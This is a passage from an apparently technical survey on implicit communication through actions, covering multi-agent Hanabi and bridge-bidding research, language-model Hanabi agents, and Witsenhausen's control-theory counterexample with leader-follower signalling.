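The movement is the same in all three cases. An observer that mistakes the patrolling robot for a delivery robot will become fairly confident that the corridor is blocked, with no evidence for it. If it makes the same mistake about the rubble-clearing robot, it will treat good evidence that the corridor is clear as evidence that it is blocked.

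Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version of this update, in which the hidden state is the whole history of the episode. Since a teammate acts only on what it has observed, the observer has to work out, for each possible history, what the teammate would have seen and what it would then have done. This is rarely practical to calculate exactly. If agents also use such beliefs to choose their actions, each needs beliefs about the others' beliefs, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Hu and Foerster instead trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, to learn a rough equivalent from experience.

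### What a hint reveals, and what choosing it reveals

Much of the research on this kind of inference uses Hanabi. Its 50 cards come in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in a teammate's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game, and under the usual research rules the team then scores zero.

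Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, distinguish two kinds of information in an action like a hint. Environment information is what the action reveals through the world. If a player points out a green card, the observer learns that the card is green, whatever the player's reasons. Choice information comes from the player's taking this action rather than another, and the observer can extract it only by knowing something about the player's policy.

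At the start of a game only 1s are playable, and three of the ten green cards are 1s. If the receiver knows only that a card is green, and we ignore the cards it can see elsewhere, the card is playable with probability 0.3. If the players have agreed to point out a single card by colour only when it is playable, the same hint makes the card certain to be playable. If the sender is less strict, and gives the hint 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability by Bayes' rule is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

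Actions differ in how much choice information and environment information they convey. In the game described earlier, the scout's step towards the goal conveys only choice information, because stepping left does not itself uncover anything about where the goal is. Removing a screen so that a partner can see what is behind it conveys mostly environment information.

### Exploration makes actions harder to read

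An observer can learn from an agent's choice of action only if the agent chooses consistently, and agents in training are deliberately inconsistent. They have to try actions they do not currently rate as best to discover better ones. In a common scheme called ε-greedy exploration, an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest, known as the greedy action. Its teammates cannot tell whether a given action was random or greedy.

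A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 possible actions. Suppose an agent reserves one of them for a situation that comes up one time in a hundred. Without exploration, the action would identify the situation with certainty. If ε is 0.1, the agent takes the reserved action with probability 0.905 when the situation arises and 0.005 when it does not, so a teammate who sees the action should be only 65% sure of the situation. The teammate should be less sure if the situation is rarer, and when ε is 1 the action conveys nothing about it.

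When agents explore during training, their random actions make it harder for teammates to learn what their choices mean. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) addresses this by giving agents an extra input during training. The environment still carries out the action an agent takes, but its teammates also see the greedy action it would have taken without exploring. After training, the agents stop exploring, so they always take the greedy action and teammates can observe it directly in the game. The extra input is a dedicated channel, but the trained agents don't use it and communicate only implicitly.

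Hu and Foerster first tried this in a small game in which two players each receive one of two cards. The second player sees the first player's action before choosing its own. The players can guarantee 8 points without communicating, and 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. A simple learner averaged about 9.5 points without the extra input and 9.97 with it. In Hanabi, over 13 training runs, the extra input raised the average five-player score from 21.18 to 22.06 but did not improve the three-player score (23.69 against 23.71).

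### Rewarding an agent for improving its partner's beliefs

SAD makes actions easier to read but does not directly encourage agents to be informative. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, added a reward for that. Their method, policy-belief learning, uses two neural networks. The belief module takes in the partner's actions and other public information, and estimates the partner's private information. The policy takes in this estimate along with what the agent can see for itself, and chooses an action. Training alternates between the two:

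1. Pre-train a policy that ignores the partner.
2. Play many games with the current policy, and train the belief module to predict each player's private information from its actions.
3. Hold the belief module fixed and train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for actions that improve the partner's belief.
4. Go back to step 2, because the new policy has changed what actions mean.

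The belief module is a learned version of Bayes' rule. As the policy changes, retraining the module on new games keeps its inferences based on the current version.

The bonus for an action is log(b / b*), where b is the probability the partner assigns to the truth after the action and b* is the highest probability it had assigned to the truth before. With base-2 logarithms, an action that raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/2 gives a bonus of 2. If the probability then falls to 1/4, the agent loses 1, and raising it back to 1/2 gives nothing, so an agent cannot gain by confusing its partner and then correcting the confusion. The total reward is the ordinary reward plus α times the bonus, where the weight α started at 5 in the bridge experiments and gradually decreased. The decrease makes sense because an informative action may be a poor move in other ways, a trade-off that control theorists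 have studied closely.

The bonus also makes it easier to tell whether these agents signal in the biologists' sense, because part of the reward depends only on how an action changes the partner's beliefs.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to bidding in contract bridge, where two pairs of partners compete and each player holds 13 cards. Players take turns to bid, naming a number of tricks and a trump suit. The final bid becomes the contract, which the partnership that made it must fulfil. A bid is an environment action because it may become the contract and every later bid must be higher. But partners use low bids largely to describe their cards to each other. The experiment used a simplified version in which the opponents always passed. Software estimated the score by working out how many tricks perfect play would win, averaged over 20 random deals of the opponents' cards.

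The researchers expressed scores as a fraction of the maximum and tested the agents on 30,000 deals that they had not trained on. The pre-trained policy averaged 0.038. Removing parts of the method had these effects, averaged over six training runs:

- **Ignoring the partner.** This agent improved faster at first, but it soon got stuck, and the full method overtook it after about 400 updates.
- **No bonus.** With α set to zero, agents again learned faster early on and then fell behind.
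- **No alternation.** Agents did worse when the belief module was trained once and never updated, even with the same number of policy updates.
- **Short memory.** Agents that could remember only the most recent bid scored 0.065, less than those with the full history.

The bonus helped, but agents without it also learned to bid reasonably well. An earlier program, Penetrative Q-Learning, depended on separate networks for different rounds of bidding and a hand-written rule for picking the final contract. Its score dropped considerably when Tian and colleagues removed the rule.

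The agents' code looks quite natural. Bridge players often value a hand by counting 4 points for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack, which gives an average of 10 points per hand, or 2.5 per suit. When the first agent opened with one spade, it held an average of 4.5 points in spades and 11.2 overall. Its partner's estimates after this bid averaged 4.6 and 11.1. Passing was also informative. The passing agent held 5.4 points on average, and its partner estimated 5.3. These averages show that the partner had learned the general meaning of each bid, but they don't measure how accurate its beliefs were on individual deals.

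Bridge partners in this experiment shared one belief module, so each could check exactly how its actions changed the other's beliefs. Tian and colleagues dropped the shared module in a task called Silent Guide, in which a guide knew which of three landmarks a listener should go to but could not send messages. The two agents had separate belief modules trained on different data, and the guide's bonus was calculated from its own module, as a stand-in for the listener's. The guide learned to approach the right landmark, and the listener learned to follow. Without the bonus, the listener ignored the guide and went to a spot in the middle of the three landmarks.

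### Turning hints into a code

In policy-belief learning, agents have to discover which actions can carry which information. Wang and colleagues' Implicit Channel Protocol instead gives the whole team a ready-made table that matches messages to "scouting actions". These actions gather or reveal information, and their other effects are negligible or the same for all of them. Hanabi hints qualify because each one uses up exactly one token. On its turn, an agent either takes an ordinary action or decides to send a message. A separate message policy then chooses the message, and the table converts it into a scouting action. The other agents see the action and use the table to recover the message.

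The table only links message numbers to actions, so the agents still have to learn what the messages should mean. Wang and colleagues trained them in two ways. In the first, they fixed a random table at the start and let the agents learn with it. In the second, they trained the agents with a real message channel, then removed it, assigned its messages to scouting actions, and trained the agents a little more.

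A single action can also give several teammates different information. The method comes from a puzzle in which players can see each other's hats but not their own, and have to guess the colour of their own. Suppose there are five scouting actions, numbered 0 to 4. Ann wants to tell Ben the number 3, Cat the number 4 and Dan the number 1. A rule that everyone knows determines each number from things that every player except its recipient can see. Ann adds the three numbers to get 8, divides by 5 and is left with a remainder of 3, so she takes action 3.

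- Ben knows that Cat's and Dan's numbers are 4 and 1. He calculates 3 − 5 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5.
- Cat knows that Ben's and Dan's numbers are 3 and 1. She calculates 3 − 4 = −1, which is 4 modulo 5.
- Dan knows that Ben's and Cat's numbers are 3 and 4. He calculates 3 − 7 = −4, which is 1 modulo 5.

Three players have each learned their number, one of five possible, from a single choice among five actions. The scout's combined code, described earlier, works the same way, with 2 in place of 5. As with that code, an outsider who sees only the action learns nothing about any one player's number, provided the numbers are independent and all equally likely.

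Wang and colleagues tested the protocol on three tasks. In Guessing Numbers, each of three agents has a digit that only the others can see. An agent can guess its own digit or give a hint, which reveals whether one segment is lit in a seven-segment display of another agent's digit. The segment provides at most 1 bit of environment information, but the agent chooses from 14 hints, so its choice can convey up to log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. That is enough to identify a digit, which takes 3.3 bits. Agents with a random table took 8.63 turns on average to finish, against about 12.4 for agents trained without the protocol. In principle, five turns are enough: one hint to give two agents their digits by a modular sum, another to give the third agent its digit, and three guesses.

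In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a five-by-five grid. Each sees the others' goals but not its own, and can either move or reveal a neighbouring square. Agents using a protocol with a random table scored 2.17 times as much as those without the protocol.

The third task was four-player Hanabi. Agents using modular sums averaged 24.91 points out of 25, compared with 23.81 for SAD, the best earlier learned agent, and got a perfect score in 91% of games, compared with 41% for SAD. Each method's results come from its best training run, chosen from more than three runs for modular sums and 13 for SAD, but the gap is too large for this selection to matter much.

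It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning. The researchers supplied the modular sum, and hand-written Hanabi programs had used the same idea for years. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists one of these programs, combined with search, with a score of 24.96 for four players. Hu and Foerster had already noted how far SAD lagged behind such programs with three or more players, and suggested this was partly because it did not deliberately explore different conventions. The protocol's result is good evidence of how much information the choice of a hint can carry, but not that agents would find such an efficient code by themselves.

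More recent self-play results are also close to the maximum. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports on Ataraxos, an agent that searches ahead before it moves. When every player searched, it averaged 24.65 points with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five.

### Is a fixed code an explicit channel in all but name?

The protocol can reasonably be called explicit. Its agents have an alphabet, a policy for choosing messages and a table for decoding them. In one version, they even learn to communicate over a dedicated channel, which the researchers then remove. Since all scouting actions have much the same side effects, an agent can choose between them almost as freely as between symbols.

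By the channel criterion, though, a hint is still an environment action, because it uses up a token. Deciding whether to give a hint is an ordinary move with consequences for the game, while the choice of which hint to give is very nearly a message under this protocol.

We can test how closely actions resemble a dedicated channel by shuffling the table. On a dedicated channel, swapping two symbols in everybody's table would make no difference. Wang and colleagues tried six random shuffles in Hanabi, keeping the message policy fixed and retraining only the action policy. The final scores varied, and some were higher than before. Some of this variation may come from the retraining, but it suggests that it still mattered which cards each hint pointed out. If shuffling made no difference in some other game, the channel there would in effect be explicit.

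Fixing the table in advance does not settle the question, because people also agree in advance on what actions mean. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, publishes detailed conventions for what hints convey beyond their literal content. But a fixed table works only with partners who follow the same convention, so *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) considered agents based on the hat puzzle unsuitable for playing with people or unfamiliar programs.

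### Why private conventions fail with strangers

Agents that develop their own conventions have this problem too. They normally train by self-play, in which teammates learn together and are then tested together. Cross-play tests whether agents can work with strangers by pairing agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

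*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that SAD agents averaged 23.97 points in two-player Hanabi with their training partners but 2.52 with SAD agents from other training runs. These agents also differed in network design, which may have lowered the second score. Each agent had learned to interpret hints using its own team's policy, so with a stranger it misread them and confidently played the wrong cards, like the observer who mistakes a rubble-clearing robot for a delivery robot.

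An earlier method, Other-Play, stops agents from basing conventions on arbitrary differences between things that are equivalent under the rules, such as the five colours in Hanabi. Other-Play agents scored an average of 21.77 when paired with agents from other training runs. But the designer has to specify the equivalences, and many arbitrary conventions don't depend on them. Other-Play agents consistently learned to hint a card's rank to mean "play this". When Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent trained to hint colour for the same purpose, they averaged 4.05.

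Cross-play might also be too easy a test, since the agents usually come from the same code with different random starting points. To check this, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 Other-Play agents using 22 variants of the code and discarded the 11 variants that played badly. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents averaged 4.89 points with strangers trained on the same variant and 4.85 with strangers trained on different ones. This suggests that small differences in code matter little, at least for one method in one game. We can't infer from it how well agents would play with partners who learned in an entirely different way, as people do.

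### Learning without private conventions

Off-belief learning addresses the problem by changing the policy an agent uses to interpret actions. In training, the agent treats every past action as if it came from a fixed policy π₀ and assumes that all future actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. The simplest π₀ acts at random. The probability π(a | s) is then the same in every state, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule, as it does for the patrolling robot. This removes choice information and leaves only environment information, which Hu and colleagues call "grounded".

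The agents can still inform each other on purpose. An agent expects its partner to make good use of grounded information from now on, so telling the partner that a card is green is worthwhile. But the agent cannot learn to use that hint as a code for something else, because no partner in training would interpret it that way.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gets 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also opt out for a small reward. Agents trained by self-play used the light. In about half of the runs, "on" came to mean the cat, and in the rest it meant the dog, so pairs from different runs won 10 points about half the time and lost 10 otherwise. Off-belief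 agents removed the barrier and won 5 points with any partner. They ignored the light, even though it was a dedicated channel, because a random policy gives it no meaning. Off-belief learning thus removes communication that depends on a private agreement, whether it uses messages or actions.

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network to sample hidden cards that fit what the agent had observed, assuming that π₀ had chosen all the actions so far. The agent then learned from a short simulated continuation with those cards instead of from what happened in the real game. Giving an ordinary learner the grounded beliefs as an extra input would not work, because the agents would still develop conventions. Hu and colleagues also proved that in turn-based games, if the setting for how strongly agents favour the best action is fixed, a given π₀ leads to only one policy π₁, so in theory separate runs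 should produce identical agents.

In two-player Hanabi, agents scored almost as well with agents from other training runs (20.85 points on average) as with themselves (20.92). They could identify both the colour and the rank of over 60% of the cards they played. The best agents score over 24 out of 25, so conventions appear to be worth only about 4 points in this version of the game.

Repeating the procedure brings some choice information back in a controlled way. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level 1 agent, which shares useful facts and makes sensible moves. If its partner passes up an action that looks good, the level 2 agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 points with themselves and 23.76 with unfamiliar partners. With a program trained to imitate people, Other-Play agents scored 8.55 and level 4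 agents scored 16.76. The level 4 agents still scored far lower with this program than with each other, because people have conventions that nobody could derive from the rules.

### Partners with conventions of their own

An agent that plays with people has to learn their conventions from examples or instructions. Bridge is a demanding test because some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) first used a million deals played by WBridge5 to train a network to imitate it. WBridge5 is a strong program that bids according to a system popular with casual human partnerships. The network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's bids correctly.

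They then improved the agent with a search that applies Bayes' rule by sampling. The search deals the hidden cards at random and replays the bidding so far. At each bid, it keeps the deal with a probability equal to the chance that the player would have made that bid with those cards. If the network's estimate of that chance is 20%, the deal survives that bid one time in five. The deals that survive every bid are a sample from the observer's updated belief, and the agent uses them to compare its possible next bids.

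Lockhart and colleagues trained one version of the agent with the imitation network as its partner and another with a copy of itself. As a partner for WBridge5, the version trained with the imitation network outperformed a second copy of WBridge5 by 0.48 international match points (IMPs, the usual tournament scale) per deal, while the self-trained version did so by only 0.12. Against a pair of WBridge5 programs, however, two copies of the self-trained version won by 0.85 IMPs per deal, compared with 0.56 for the other version. Agents that can adjust their code together do better as a team but become less useful to outsiders.

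A human expert, one of the researchers, also played 32 deals with both the agent and WBridge5, without being told which was which. The expert scored 0.97 IMPs per deal more with the agent, but the standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be chance. The expert noticed that the agent tended to bid simply and directly, which is less likely to go wrong if partners interpret a bid slightly differently.

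In Hanabi, language models offer a different way of acquiring human conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models from around 2025. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, less than specialised agents or experienced human players. The models struggled to keep track of what each player knew. Scores for four leading models fell by between 1.2 and 3.7 points when the models had to make their own deductions from past hints instead of getting them from the game software. But when the researchers mixed two models in one team, its score was between those of teams using only one of the models, with no sign of the collapse seen in SAD agents. This result is preliminary because they tried only one pair of models.

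Newer models do considerably better by writing programs that play the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write and refine a policy for playing with unfamiliar partners. In some runs they also gave the models the H-Group's beginner conventions in writing. They tested the policies with a bot that follows those conventions, and with bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) that had learned from over 100,000 games between people. The table gives average scores in two-player games.

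| Policy | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
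| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Self-play with more exploration almost closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but those agents did very badly with the H-Group bot. Agreement between runs of one algorithm is evidently not enough to work well with partners who learned differently. Off-belief agents did well with the bots trained on human games, but they scored only about a point more than the self-play agents with the H-Group bot, whose hints mean more than their literal content. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the H-Group conventions raised its score with that bot by more than 5 points. Having the conventions did not help it with the bots trained on human games, which may not follow them.

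The last row comes from a hybrid method, in which Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and penalised it for departing from the actions that GPT-6 Astra's program would have taken. The penalty steered the network towards the written conventions, and self-play trained it to use them well. The network scored higher with the H-Group bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). All of these partners were programs, however, and Chirra and colleagues caution against taking the results as evidence that the policies would work well with people.

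## Signalling through a physical system, with and without a message channel

Choosing one Hanabi hint over another has little effect except on what teammates know, but most environment actions do more. A robot that swerves to show a partner where it is heading also changes its own position, possibly for the worse. A controller is a rule for choosing inputs to a system based on observations, and the same input may have to both steer the system and inform another controller. Control theorists call this the dual role of control. In some simple cases, they have worked out how much performance is lost when one input has to do both, and how a message channel changes that loss.

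### Witsenhausen's problem

Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, described two controllers that each act once on a system whose state is a single number. The starting state x₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

1. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds an input u₁, which moves the state to x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
2. The second controller observes y = x₁ + n, where the noise n is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It subtracts an input u₂, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

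The controllers try to minimise a shared cost,

J = E[k²u₁² + x₂²],

where E is the average over starting states and noise, and k sets the price of the first controller's input. The first controller knows the state but has to pay to move it. The second can move it for free but doesn't know exactly where it is. The second controller's best choice is to subtract the average value of x₁ given y, so the difficulty lies in choosing the first controller's rule.

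Witsenhausen proved that when the second controller doesn't know what the first one saw, the best linear rule can lose to a nonlinear one, even in a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. A linear rule multiplies the observation by a constant. It was natural to expect such a rule to be best, but the proof covered only a single station that remembers everything it has observed.

Under a linear rule, x₁ = αx₀ for some constant α, and the cost is

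k²(1 − α)²σ² + α²σ² / (1 + α²σ²).

The first term penalizes moving the state, and the second is the error that the second controller can't remove. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) describes σ = 5 and k = 0.2 as the most studied case. With these values, the total cost is 25/26, or about 0.962, if the state is left alone, and exactly 1 if it is moved to zero. The best linear rule is only slightly better, with a cost of 0.96.

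Witsenhausen's alternative is to move the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The noise would have to exceed five standard deviations to make one value of x₁ look like the other. Later researchers improved on this by using more levels. The table shows the costs at each stage. The figures for the nonlinear rules come from *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012), and the others follow from the formula above.

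| First controller's rule | Cost of moving the state | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the state alone | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Push the state to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Move to one of eight slightly sloping steps | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

*A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) gives 0.961852 for the best linear rule, which is slightly too high because even doing nothing gives a lower value.

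A linear rule does badly because it keeps all states in proportion, so states that start close together stay close together and the noise makes them hard to tell apart. This stops mattering only if the rule shrinks the whole range to almost nothing, which takes a lot of control effort because distant states must move a long way. Rounding to a grid moves each state only to the nearest level, however wide the range, and leaves gaps between levels that are usually larger than the noise. With eight levels, the first controller moves the state less than with two, but the second controller makes more mistakes.

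The advantage of rounding grows as the range widens and the penalty on pushing falls. Suppose σ = 100 and k = 0.01, and the first controller rounds to the nearest multiple of 10. The average squared push is about 100/12, which gives a penalty of 0.0008, and rare misreadings add less than 0.0001. The best linear rule still has a penalty of about 1, over a thousand times as much. Mitter and Sahai proved that this ratio has no upper limit.

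The first controller communicates in an unusual way, by changing the fact the other controller needs to know. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust point out in *Joint Communication and Control* that linear rules are poor at both control and communication, because they use more power to control the state and leave the message as complicated as before.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, worked out exactly when linear rules are best. If σ is 0.5 or less, they are best for every k. For larger σ, they are best only if k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. The standard case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.98, so linear rules are not optimal there. Lu and Li also proved that whenever linear rules are not optimal, the exact optimum is outside a very broad class of functions called tame, which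 includes every staircase with finitely many steps. The eight-step rule therefore can't be exactly optimal, though it may be extremely close.

### A leader, a follower and a shared view

The first controller in Witsenhausen's problem acts only once and has no access to the second controller's observation. Zhao and colleagues studied a version with a long sequence of states, in which the second controller waits for all its observations before estimating any of the states. If the first controller also has access to those observations and the noise is low enough, the two controllers can bring both average costs arbitrarily close to zero.

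Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, studied a problem where both controllers get good feedback from the start. A leader and a follower steer the same system over many steps, and both observe its state exactly. Only the leader knows the target x*, and it has no message channel. If the state is a single number, it changes according to

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b v_t + c q_t + w_t,

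where v_t is the leader's input, q_t is the follower's, and w_t is a random disturbance with variance W. The cost depends on the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the inputs.

The follower keeps an estimate of the target, which the leader can also calculate because it has seen the same states and knows the follower's method. Both controllers calculate the standard optimal inputs for steering towards this estimate. The leader adds a signal s_t to its standard input m_t, so its input is v_t = m_t + s_t.

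The follower knows the current state, its own input and the formula for m_t, so it can predict everything about the next state except the signal and the disturbance. Subtracting the prediction gives

y_t = x_{t+1} − (a x_t + b m_t + c q_t) = b s_t + w_t.

If the follower predicts a state of 3.0 and it turns out to be 3.4, the difference of 0.4 is the leader's signal plus noise, so the physical system acts as a noisy communication channel.

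The leader steers towards an estimate it knows to be wrong, so the follower learns about the target only from the added signal. If the leader steered towards the true target, its ordinary input would also reveal the target. Chen and Gündüz avoided this mainly because it makes the follower's error much harder to calculate, and they say it isn't clear which choice performs better.

### How much the signal achieves, and what it costs

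The leader sends the follower's current error, e_t, which is the target minus the follower's estimate. If the error has variance Σ_t and the leader wants a signal with average power P, it sends

s_t = √(P/Σ_t) e_t.

The follower uses y_t to make the best possible correction to its estimate. The variance of its error then becomes

Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t / (1 + b²P/W).

As the error shrinks, the leader magnifies it more, so every step reduces the variance by the same factor. Each step carries ½ log₂(1 + b²P/W) bits.

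The signal also disturbs the system. In *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, Chen and Gündüz (2025) calculated the added cost for a simpler arrangement, in which one controller steers a system towards zero while sending an unrelated message to an observer. The system has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The signal raises the long-run cost per step by (b²Γ + G)P, where G is the cost of a unit of squared input and Γ is the cost, from then on, of a unit of squared deviation in the state.

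Suppose a = b = 1 and squared states and squared inputs each have weight 1. Then Γ satisfies Γ² = Γ + 1, so Γ is about 1.62 and the extra cost is 2.62P. If the disturbance has variance 0.1, the controller's cost without a signal is about 0.16 per step. The table shows the effect of different amounts of power if the follower's error starts with variance 5.

| Signal power P | Error variance after one step | After three steps | Bits per step | Extra cost per step, with a single controller |
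|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.66 | 2.36 |

Doubling the rate from half a bit to one bit triples the extra cost, and doubling it again to two bits would multiply that cost by five. These costs are only a guide to the leader's problem, because a signal that depends on the target may push the state partly in a useful direction. But they show why the leader shouldn't just inform the follower as fast as possible.

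The 2025 paper also proves a separation result for cases where the controller and the observer both see the state exactly. For any allowed increase in control cost, the most informative input is the ordinary optimal input plus an independent Gaussian signal. An engineer can therefore design the controller as if there were no message, and then design the code for an ordinary noisy channel. This separation no longer holds when the observations are noisy, where Chen and Gündüz give only a lower bound on how much information the system can carry.

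Adding an independent signal to a linear rule would also be useless in Witsenhausen's problem, because the second controller needs to know x₁ and the signal would only add another random part of x₁ to estimate. The leader's task is easier because the target is fixed before the episode begins and the leader cannot change it.

### How close the follower gets to having been told

Chen and Gündüz proved that the follower's error variance shrinks to zero at least geometrically if the signal power stays above a fixed positive level in every direction. This version of the theorem assumes that the leader can push the state in every direction. A leader that can push in only some directions has to send different parts of the target in turn, but the error still shrinks to zero.

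Ideally, the leader would let the signal fade once the follower had a good estimate. Under the one-dimensional formula, the error disappears completely only if the signal fades slowly enough that its total power over time grows without limit. If the signal loses a fixed percentage of its power at every step, some error always remains, although it may be far too small to matter.

The researchers simulated systems with four state variables and compared their scheme with two benchmarks. In one, the follower received the exact target at the start over a perfect, free message channel. No scheme without a channel can achieve a lower cost, so this benchmark gives a lower bound. In the other, the leader worked alone. Its cost was typically more than twice the lower bound, while the cost of the scheme with an optimised signal came close to the bound.

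A version with hand-chosen signal power also did well. It reduced the follower's error faster than the optimised version but had a higher cost, because its strong early signals disturbed the system. In a second set of simulations, the leader needed the follower's help to reach the target. The pair failed without communication, but their cost was again close to the lower bound when the leader used the signal.

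These results show that a physical system can be a good substitute for a message channel when both sides see it clearly, but not how much of the benefit requires a deliberate signal. Even a leader steering towards the true target in the ordinary way would give the follower a cue, and neither benchmark includes a follower that uses it. The follower also has an exact model of the system and knows the leader's code in advance, whereas learning agents would have to discover both.

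### Why not just install a message channel?

A designer who wanted the follower to know the target would probably give the leader a radio. Witsenhausen's problem may be hard only because it rules out a communication channel that any sensible engineer would add. The control theorist John Doyle made an objection of this kind after a symposium at MIT in 2009.

The objection is correct if the channel is good enough. With a perfect channel, the first controller could send x₀ and leave the state alone, and the second could then subtract exactly x₀, making the total cost zero. More generally, Grover and Sahai draw on work by Ho and Chang to conclude that signalling through the system has no advantage when the message channel is noiseless, has unlimited capacity, and delivers messages faster than the effects of actions travel through the system. Speed matters because otherwise a controller may observe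 the effect of a push, and have to respond, before the message about the push arrives.

The scout's task is much simpler, and its one-bit channel meets the same standard, so signalling by movement has no advantage over using the channel. Training may still produce the movement code.

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, reply that no real channel has infinite capacity or perfect reliability. A message of R bits can reduce the standard deviation of a Gaussian state by at most a factor of 2^R. If σ is 100, a two-bit message on its own leaves a standard deviation of at least 25, far more than the noise in the second controller's observation. For any channel of finite capacity, there are cases where nonlinear signalling through the state beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Nuno Martins had already found cases where nonlinear rules that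 ignored the message channel did better than linear rules that used it. A very good channel also costs money to install and run, and it may be unnecessary if the controllers can signal through the system.

Grover and Sahai report that implicit communication through a physical system can outperform various explicit schemes by an arbitrarily large factor, even when both channels are noisy and inputs and errors have the same weights in both cases. The advantage comes from being able to simplify the state before conveying it, as in Witsenhausen's two-level rule.

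Doyle's second objection was that the result might depend on Gaussian noise and average quadratic costs. Michael Rotkowitz had shown that linear rules are optimal for the same system under a different measure, the worst-case ratio of the size of the outcome to the size of the starting state and noise. Grover and Sahai answer that engineers often know roughly how large the noise will be. Dividing by the size of the noise hides the fact that a system with little noise should have a lower quadratic cost.

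They also show that rounding works without Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise is always smaller than a known number a. The first controller rounds the state to a grid with points 2a apart, so it never moves the state by more than a. The noise is too small to make one grid point look like another, so the second controller always identifies the right one, and the total cost is at most k²a². If the noise is uniform with variance 1, a is √3. With k = 0.2, rounding then costs at most 0.12, compared with 0.96 for the best linear rule when σ = 5. Grover and Sahai prove that rounding can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor in this setting, in both average and worst-case cost.

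This convincingly answers the claim that a message channel makes signalling through the system unnecessary. A designer may still have good reason to include a channel, since even a limited one can be very useful as long as its messages don't repeat what the other controller can already see.

### Using both channels at once

In their other paper, Grover and Sahai added a message channel with a fixed number of bits to Witsenhausen's problem. They worked out how to use the channel from a simplified version of the problem, in which the state is a binary number and noise completely scrambles the less significant digits but leaves the others untouched.

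Suppose the state is 101.11 in binary, which is 5.75. Noise hides the last three digits from the second controller, and the message can carry only two digits. The best strategy treats the digits as follows.

| Digit | What a 1 in this place is worth | What the first controller does |
|---|---|---|
| First: 1 | 4 | Nothing, because the second controller can see it |
| Second: 0 | 2 | Nothing, because the second controller can see it |
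| Third: 1 | 1 | Sends it in the message |
| Fourth: 1 | 1/2 | Sends it in the message |
| Fifth: 1 | 1/4 | Pushes the state so that it becomes 0 |

The state is now 101.10, or 5.5. The second controller reads 10 from its observation and 11 from the message, and it knows that the last digit is always 0, so it can subtract exactly 5.5. The only cost is for the first controller's push of one quarter. If the first controller could not make even that push, only the last digit would be unknown.

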